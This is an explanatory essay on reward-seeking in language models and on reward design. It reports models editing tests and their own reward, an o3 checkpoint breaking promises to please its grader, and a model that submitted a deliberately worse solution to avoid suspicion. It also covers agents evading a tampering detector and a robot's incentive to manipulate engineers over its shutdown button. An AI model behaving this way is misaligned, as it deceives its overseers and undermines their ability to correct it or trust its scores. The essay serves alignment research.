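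Bad behaviour is also ambiguous. A model that cheats on a test might be trying to get a high score, or training might have strengthened a habit of cheating in that particular way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this only partly resolves the ambiguity. Turner lists four things that a line such as "to get a higher reward, I should do X" could mean. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts in which AI systems talk about reward, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking it for its own sake. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief.

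### Gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

People use "reward hacking" to mean both specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, and tampering with the reward signal, such as rewriting the grader to always return the top score.

A reward-seeking model chooses its actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from gaming and tampering, which are kinds of action. A reward-seeking model might write an entirely honest program because it expects the grader to check for honesty, while a model that has learned to skip difficult tests may do so out of habit, without considering the grader.

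### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a more direct test of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues reasoned that if a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change what it does.

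The easiest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When researchers tried this, models often ignored the statement unless the prompt also told them to think about it. Models could also recognise the set-up as a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the users' as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. A reward-seeking model could do the same if it thought the real grader was checking for loyalty to users.

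The researchers therefore implanted the beliefs through further training:

1. They described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. They trained a copy of the model under study to predict the text of these documents.
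4. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
5. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each one used a given style.

The documents describe what the authorities want but never how AI models respond, so the copies can't simply imitate behaviour they have read about.

The second authority is there because early experiments with only one went wrong. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A helpful model might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, but it can't easily do so if the documents describe users who want the opposite.

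In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the researchers call the resulting measure the grader gap:

Grader gap = (how often the model uses style f when the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers the opposite) − (how often it uses f when their preferences are swapped)

If the two copies use the style in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means the two authorities influence the model equally, or not at all, and a negative gap means the other authority has more influence.

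Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for most comparisons the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

They set the grader against three other authorities: people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control. The style choices were deliberately trivial: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and how a program should handle errors.

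### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This run trained the model's capabilities without any safety training, and the checkpoints were never public products. The researchers further trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

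Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. For each comparison, the researchers put the probability that the gap grew by any amount at 1.000 to three decimal places. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The gap between users and EU law probably grew too (0.98), but by much less.

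The trend also varied by task. It was clear on short Python exercises, but on a set of more realistic exercises the probability of a rise was only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that models may recall the implanted information less often in some settings.

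Recall could also explain part of the main result, because later checkpoints mentioned the implanted information more often in their reasoning. When the researchers kept only the answers that recalled it correctly, the probability that the average grader gap still rose was at least 0.997. However, on the ten tasks they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers, so this is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the gap grew among answers with similar amounts of reasoning, and that the comparisons without the grader changed little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, their responses to every authority should have strengthened.

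On the original four tasks, the models mentioned the grader's preferences in their written reasoning far more than anyone else's, and hardly ever mentioned those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Every checkpoint could state the implanted preferences accurately when asked, but in many cases the models may have followed the grader without considering that someone else wanted the opposite. Doing so still counts as reward-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that they would knowingly choose the grader over their developers.

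### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks, because few people would mind if a model changed its quotation marks to please a grader. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

In the main test, a model needs administrator rights to finish a coding task. To get them, it has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The researchers measured how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition:

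| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion changed its behaviour little. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed.

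Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made promises more salient to it. In a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished task, so it decided to break its promise. The researchers chose which transcript to display, so this one shows that such reasoning occurs but not how common it is. The promise test also resembles the situations in the documents, so it is better evidence of dishonesty of that kind than of dishonesty in general.

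### How far to trust the measure

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap reveals whom a model is trying to please. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three kinds of task, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

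The researchers blame that version's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing training had the weakest effect. The scores still moved towards users compared with the original model, so the method is more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for establishing whom the model favours overall.

The other check used models that the researchers hadn't trained themselves. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. The table gives their average grader gaps for the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python exercises:

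| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had already noticed that this training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. The implanted documents did not mention editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as a particular trick. The result for Kimi is weaker, and its gaps on the promise task were sometimes negative.

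All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The trend also depends on how the researchers measured it. When they stated the preferences in the prompt, the gap didn't grow between the early and late checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank. They argue that this method fails because models recognise the test, and some of their transcripts show this. Their other objection is that the method didn't show the increase they expected, which is a less independent reason to prefer the implanted beliefs.

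The researchers had to adjust their recipe for implanting beliefs extensively before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to influence it. Each result also comes from a modified copy of the model, and they didn't test broadly for unintended effects of the modification. They did search about 80,000 answers for signs that a model doubted the implanted information, and found no clear case. One answer raised the possibility that the information was a red herring, but the model still seemed to believe it later in the same answer. Future models may be more suspicious of implanted information, or better at hiding their suspicion.

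Even a perfect measurement of the gap wouldn't show whether a model seeks reward as an end or as a means. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake could have the same gap as one that seeks approval so that developers won't modify it.

### A request for a number

An even simpler experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026), researchers asked checkpoints from the o3 training run for a number, but included a stray note in the prompt suggesting that a different kind of number would be rewarded. In the version Højmark and colleagues show, the user wants an odd number and the note describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint reasons about the note and answers 4.

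Checkpoints from late in the run followed the note more often than early checkpoints or the version of o3 that OpenAI released. They followed it when it used words such as "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so they weren't merely responding to anything unusual in the prompt. The researchers also wrote the note in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. By the end of the run, the model would decode this version by reasoning alone and then follow it.

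Plain warnings reduced this behaviour but didn't stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the note even when the prompt said doing so would be misaligned and the developers didn't want it. It also did so when the prompt said a person would read its reasoning. In some of those cases, it decided the threat was a bluff.

One commenter on these results thought the model must want little beyond its reward on the current task, because a model that wanted to keep its influence after deployment, or was hiding a longer-term plan, would have good reason not to cheat so openly on an easy test. One of the researchers replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to cheat. Its earlier training had also given it little reason to appear well behaved. Even a model with a hidden aim might correctly judge that cheating on a toy problem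 wouldn't lead developers to do expensive retraining.

The reply shows why open cheating can't rule out a hidden aim, but it doesn't show that the model had one, and the researcher doubted that the model was coherently pursuing one. The lower rate in the released o3 is also hard to interpret, because safety training may have weakened the tendency or taught the model to recognise tests of this kind. The researcher thought that at least some of the improvement came from recognition, because when o3 declined to follow the note, it discussed at length the possibility that it was being tested.

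### Training with loopholes

If models can learn to follow hints about reward, it matters what they learn from training environments that reward the wrong thing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes four environments with deliberate loopholes. Models could earn more reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, copying text that an automatic measure scored highly, overstating their confidence in an answer, or altering an exposed score field.

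The models often found these loopholes without being told to look for them. Ordinary task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only performance would have missed the problem. The tricks carried over to other settings to a limited extent. They also passed to other models trained on the first model's outputs, and in several cases they persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning.

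These results fit Turner's account of training, in which reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A model that happened to alter the score field would become more likely to do so again, whether or not a high score was its goal. The limited transfer also suggests that the models learned something narrower than a general pursuit of reward.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an older experiment, tested whether a language model that learns small tricks goes on to larger ones. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained the model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattering users' political views and later by marking unfinished checklist items as done. The last task, which was not part of the training, let the model see and edit the program that computed its reward.

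The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model that hadn't trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training on milder gaming appears to have made tampering possible but very rare. Turner takes the rarity as support for his view, since the model almost always left alone a reward it could edit. However, the experiment used a model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how often a current model would tamper.

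### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Developers now check the models they release for thoughts about graders, and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) that early versions speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

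A model can be aware of a grader without changing its behaviour, just as a student can know that a teacher will mark an essay and still write what they think. A commenter on *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post about the grader-gap study, quotes the main findings on this from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Most of the awareness seemed to be a passive expectation of being graded, but in some cases the model appeared to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. This was most common in coding environments with graders that were easy to exploit.

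Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness. Three behaviours that graders seemed to encourage became rarer, and the model's reward for its behaviour fell. This is causal evidence, which probes alone can't provide. But the behaviours were mostly habits of style and presentation, and suppressing grader awareness didn't cause any serious misbehaviour. Making the training environments more like real use also changed some of these habits considerably but reduced awareness only modestly, so the habits must have other causes too.

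Some incidents are harder to dismiss as matters of style. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR, which evaluates AI systems and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident that July seemed to be acting mainly to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

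### Is it all specification gaming?

Turner argued in 2025 that the reward hacking people had observed was almost entirely specification gaming. A system would prove his prediction wrong if it reliably chose reward over completing the task, did so across varied tasks, learned this through standard training, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The result must appear in a peer-reviewed paper or a major laboratory's technical report, or be a credible replication.

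| Evidence | Does the model choose reward over the task? | Does it come from standard training? | Does the model act on the signal itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints, broken promises | Not tested, since completing the task earned the reward | Yes, apart from the implanted beliefs | No |
| o3 checkpoints, number requests | Often, but only in one simple task | Yes | No |
| Environments with loopholes | Sometimes, with limited transfer | Only in environments with deliberate loopholes | Yes, in the one with a score field |
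| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | In 45 of 32,768 trials | Only after practice at gaming easier tasks | Yes |

None of this evidence meets all of Turner's conditions. The promise test comes closest to showing a strong general motive, but it sets reward against honesty, whereas Turner's test sets reward against the task. The experiments on coding style don't set reward against the task either, because the model can finish the program whichever authority it follows. The number requests do make the model choose between the task and the reward, but a model that gives the wrong number earns the reward the prompt describes without changing how it is calculated.

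Turner's claim about past cases is less secure, because some of them don't fit either category. One of his readers mentioned an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead rewrote the timer to return zero. If the timer is part of the reward function, the AI tampered with the function. If the timer only supplies information to the function, as a camera might, the AI falsified the function's inputs. The model that submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion was also trying to mislead anyone who checked its score, and Turner lists deceiving the process that assigns reward as a way to influence the signal. But that one incident doesn't establish the reliable preference his test requires.

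A more important difficulty is that specification gaming describes what a model does, so a model can game a specification because it seeks reward. Turner recognised in 2025 that a system might choose actions for their reward without tampering, and said that nobody had a reliable way to test for this. The grader-gap study now offers a partial test, in which the late o3 checkpoint's promises depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is good evidence that not all reward hacking is a collection of narrow tricks. But it can't settle Turner's prediction, because a model could base every decision on the grader's preferences and still fail his test if it never tried to influence the signal.

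Another of Turner's readers suggested that models like o3 want to "solve the task", where solving it means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Such a model might tamper with test code without wanting to set its own reward to the maximum. This explanation fits the available evidence at least as well as a desire for reward itself. To distinguish the two, researchers could give a model a way to raise its stored reward without making any task look solved, and see whether it used it even when doing so left a real task unfinished.

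## How should rewards and goals be designed in light of this?

Developers have to choose rewards before anyone knows whether the trained model will pursue them. One view is that a reward function describes what its designers want, so they should look for one that the intended behaviour maximises. Turner instead sees the reward function as a schedule of updates, in which each reward strengthens or weakens whatever the system was just doing.

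According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), reward can define a task and can also provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. For a reward maximiser, the reward function is the goal, whatever its designers intended. For a policy trained by policy gradients, the reward function determines the updates during training and has no direct effect once training stops.

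### Different rewards with the same best policy

A robot that gets a reward only for a finished diamond may take a long time to find the right steps by chance. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

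Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this, as Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designers give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is. They then add the following term to the reward for moving from s to the next state, s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot has to load its press with carbon and then run it. A finished diamond brings a reward of 10 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The designers give the loaded press a potential of 5, and the empty press and the finished task a potential of 0.

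| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the press | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Run the press | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

The original rewards are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start, and the new ones are worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The added terms cancel, because 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. They also cancel if the robot loads the press and then empties it. If the designers had only added 4.5 for every loading, a robot that loaded and emptied the press forever would collect about 23.7, compared with 13.5 for making the diamond.

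On any path, each potential along the way is likewise added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential remains. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. *Reward Shaping* traces a similar result back to Porteus in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. So even someone who watched a robot behave optimally couldn't work out exactly which rewards its designers had used.

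Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial value estimates include the potentials makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the added rewards. The added rewards therefore give the learner a head start but don't describe what the designers want, which supports treating at least part of a reward function as a schedule.

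The guarantee covers which policy is best, but training may stop before it finds that policy. Shaping also preserves bad incentives, so if rigging the counter was the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best under the shaped reward.

### What a reward can express

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward.

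One example is "always move in the same direction", on a grid where the state is just the robot's position. Going north forever and going east forever are both acceptable. But a Markov reward for stepping north from a given square can't depend on whether the robot was already going north.

The proof is easier to see in a smaller example. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two trays, painting each one red or blue, and its designers want the trays to be different colours. Let a and b be the value of painting the left tray red and blue, and c and d the value of painting the right tray red and blue:

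- Different colours: a + d or b + c
- Same colour: a + c or b + d

The two matching schemes together include the same four rewards as the two different-coloured schemes, so the two pairs have equal totals. If each different-coloured scheme is worth 10, the matching schemes also total 20, and at least one of the matching schemes must be worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable schemes better than both unacceptable ones. The designers could solve this by including the colour of the other tray in the state.

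Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all their settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward or detects that none exists. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so designers may need to know where the agent will operate.

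Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. The designers' preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about time. If the same first step comes before two possible histories, it must not reverse the preference between them, and it must scale the strength of that preference by a factor γ that depends only on the step. There is then a reward function r for which:

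U(step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) × U(h)

The preferences in the painted trays example violate the fifth condition, because painting the right tray blue is good if the left one was painted red but bad if the left one was painted blue. If preferences meet only the other four conditions, designers can still reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the whole history, but someone or something then has to remember that history.

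Goals that limit average resource use can violate the original four conditions. Suppose a robot should make as many diamonds as possible while using at most 10 units of power on average. Plan A makes 5 diamonds with 10 units, plan B makes 8 with 14, and plan C makes none with 4. The robot should prefer A to B, because B breaks the limit. But an even chance of B or C averages 4 diamonds with 9 units, which is within the limit, while an even chance of A or C averages 2.5 diamonds. Mixing C into both plans reverses the robot's preference, which violates independence.

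*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward can't represent goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward made up of several numbers at each step can capture any set of deterministic policies. According to Bowling and colleagues, this greater flexibility requires violating at least one of the five conditions.

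Reward functions often fail to account for the agent's past actions. A Markov reward that depends only on the counter's current reading can't penalise the robot for having rigged the counter earlier, whereas Dewey's utility function can, because it depends on the whole interaction history.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

Even when a suitable reward exists, designers may reward the steps towards a goal as if they were part of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. In a version for the diamond robot, the robot waits for carbon, which has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, and loads its press when the carbon arrives. Each step with the press loaded gives a reward of −1 because it uses power, but running the press produces a diamond, which gives a reward of 100. The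 robot then returns to waiting.

A robot that runs the press promptly gains an average of 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. A robot that keeps the press loaded and never runs it loses 1 a step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the designers know that a loaded press is valuable and reward it with 5 a step instead of −1. Making diamonds earns the robot 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, but keeping the press loaded earns it 5 a step, so it will never run the press. Any reward for a loaded press above about 0.99 a step has the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than a hundredth of what a diamond is worth.

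Marklund and colleagues define the mixture with the value function V for the best policy. Up to a change of scale and zero point, the designers' reward is:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the true reward and β is the degree of mixing. A β of just over 2% is enough to make the robot keep the press loaded. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β above zero leads to the worst possible result in their example, provided the final reward is large enough and opportunities to earn it are rare enough.

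They suggest that other environments are vulnerable when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can return often to states that have high value and bring much less reward than average. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases.

Potential-based shaping would give the robot the same hint safely. If the designers used V as the potential, the robot would gain reward when it loaded the press and lose the same amount when the press left that state. Without discounting, keeping the press loaded would earn no extra reward. Designers can therefore reward progress safely by rewarding changes in value, whereas rewarding the agent just for being in a valuable state can be disastrous.

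A reward model can make this mistake without its designers intending it. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she might have preferred a healthier ice cream. Common methods of learning rewards assume that people compare short sequences of events by the rewards in them, but people also consider what is likely to come next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by their long-term value, and there is enough data connecting all the states, such a method learns the value function V plus a constant instead of the reward r.

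Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung, where its learned reward was high, and stayed there. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent collected learned reward by moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder learns from transcripts that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is good. It could then repeat short exercises indefinitely without curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

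### Feedback that the agent can't turn to its advantage

Even an accurate reward for the right goal is of little use if the agent can change it before it reaches the learning algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor for feedback on the other, and the update applies only to the action it asked about.

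Suppose the diamond robot is equally likely to choose "make" or "rig". The supervisor gives 1 for "make" and 0 for "rig", but carrying out "rig" adds 10 to the next score the robot receives.

| Feedback is about | Average score for "make" | Average score for "rig" |
|---|---|---|
| The action the robot carries out | 1 | 10 |
| An action drawn separately | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary feedback, training strengthens rigging. With decoupled approval, the robot still rigs the score half the time at first, but rigging raises the scores of both actions equally, so "make" keeps its advantage of 1 and rigging becomes rarer.

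The supervisor's approval has to take long-term consequences into account, so the agent seeks approval only for its next action. Adding up approval over time would treat value as reward, the mistake that kept the robot's press loaded.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, and an agent could change that distance by pushing or throwing the blocks.

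| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that can't be altered | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows show the policy-gradient versions. With another algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Much of the improvement came from seeking approval one step at a time, since those agents tampered only when they happened to come across the blocks. The detector had caught an earlier agent in 98% of episodes, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

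Uesato and colleagues also found that the Q-learning version tampered more often, in 19% of episodes, when they left out a correction for how often it asked about each action. The feedback was the same, so predicting what an agent will pursue requires examining the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

The experiment tested decoupled approval under favourable conditions. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with access to the true rewards, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would be slower and make mistakes. The proof also assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every action by the same amount. The proof would fail if tampering raised approval only for tampering itself, for example by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good.

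### Choosing when to give reward

Designers who think of reward as a schedule of updates can also control when the agent receives it. In the CoinRun experiment, running right and seeking the coin always earned the same reward during training. If the coin had been placed randomly from the start, an agent that only ran right would have earned less, and the updates could have favoured seeking the coin. Designers can vary the training environment in this way for any unintended aim they think of.

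Designers can also decide when to stop training. Stopping earlier would have avoided the decline in quality in the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* and the late shift towards cheating in Geodesic's model. But choosing the right time requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the evaluator used in training.

If engineers discover that a counter was faulty during some trials, they can discard those trials before the updates so that the rewards from them don't reinforce rigging. But this protects only against faults that someone notices, and none of these measures guarantees what the policy will pursue in a new situation. Developers could use Højmark and colleagues' grader gap to check whether a new schedule makes a model more or less inclined to please its grader.

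### What each design fixes

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Score futures with the present utility function | The incentive to rewrite the evaluator for a higher score | Falsified observations, a mistaken goal, resistance to correction |
| Define utility on a model of the world | The incentive to falsify observations | An inaccurate model, a goal that refers to the wrong part of it, resistance to correction |
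| Learn utility from reward, with Everitt and Hutter's constraint | The incentive to falsify evidence about the goal | A judge's mistakes, possible goals that value the reading itself |
| Decoupled approval | The advantage that tampering gains by raising all feedback | Mistaken approval, tampering that raises only its own approval |
| Control when reward arrives | Reinforcement of unintended aims that designers can identify | Aims that nobody has thought to test for |

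Developers could try decoupled approval, or control the timing of reward, with any network they train by reward. The other designs assume that engineers can decide what an agent maximises, but Hubinger pointed out that nobody knew how to make a trained agent optimise a specified function. This is a serious obstacle to using those designs in language models.

Designers can combine a tampering detector with decoupled approval, as Uesato and colleagues recommend. The detector lets them penalise the tampering it finds, and decoupling avoids rewarding most of the tampering the detector misses.

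### The cost of a stable goal

An agent that judges every future by its present goal has a reason to stop its designers from correcting that goal. Suppose engineers wanted sapphires but mistakenly gave their robot a utility function that counts diamonds. The robot has the same reason to refuse their correction as it had to refuse the offer of glass beads. Telling the robot what they meant doesn't help, because its utility function doesn't take their intentions into account.

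In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. It should let its programmers change it or switch it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any agents it builds are corrigible too. An agent without these properties might behave as its programmers want until it is powerful enough to stop them from correcting it.

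Designers can't solve the problem just by making an agent indifferent to its present goal. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent would accept a correction, but it would also rewrite its own utility function.

Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which the programmers have a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether they press the button, and acts again. Its utility comes from its ordinary goal if they don't press the button, and from a separate shutdown goal if they do. The designers must decide how much utility a successful shutdown gives the agent.

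Suppose the robot expects to make 10 diamonds if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the engineers will press the button. Let c be the utility of shutting down when the button is pressed. The robot could spend effort worth one diamond on manipulating the engineers, which would either lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| First action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
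| Behave honestly | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c |
| Discourage a press | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the robot does best by discouraging the engineers from pressing the button. If c is above 10.25, it does best by provoking them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. It behaves honestly in between, but this range narrows as the robot loses less utility by manipulating them. If it lost none, only a c of exactly 10 would remove the incentive to manipulate. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too low a value gives an agent an incentive to prevent a press, and too high a value gives it an incentive to cause one.

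### Proposed answers

The technique of utility indifference sets the value of shutdown to match what the agent would otherwise have achieved. *Utility indifference* describes a version that adds an adjustment when someone presses the button:

θ = best expected utility from the ordinary goal − best expected utility from the shutdown goal

If the robot could make 10 diamonds and a perfect shutdown is worth 1, θ is 9, and the robot gets 10 whether or not it shuts down. The page reports that researchers now consider this version flawed, and it describes the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal's utility as suspicious. Suppose the robot damages its brakes, so its best possible shutdown is worth 0. If the designers calculate θ afterwards, it rises to 10 and the robot loses nothing. An indifferent robot also has no reason to spend even one diamond on repairing a broken button.

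Soares and colleagues doubt that making the agent uncertain about its goal would be enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent might experiment to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being switched off if that would stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about what satisfies people, so its uncertainty doesn't correct the programmers' mistake of telling it to maximise satisfaction.

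They also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. None of the proposals they examined in 2015 met all their requirements, which also include that the system pass on the shutdown behaviour to any agents it builds.

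*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that escaped its controls and reached its off-button would press it, which would also alert its designers to its capabilities. Soares and colleagues' result about setting the value of shutdown too high suggests that such an agent may threaten or harm people so that they switch it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. The reward would also need care, since Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent given a little reward for each step towards shutdown may stay on for ever to keep collecting it.

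Designers could also give an agent a shorter horizon. An agent that considers only how much a supervisor will approve of its next action gains nothing from keeping the button unpressed tomorrow, so it has less reason to resist correction. But the supervisor then has to do all the work of foreseeing long-term effects, and might approve an action without realising that it will make the agent harder to correct later.
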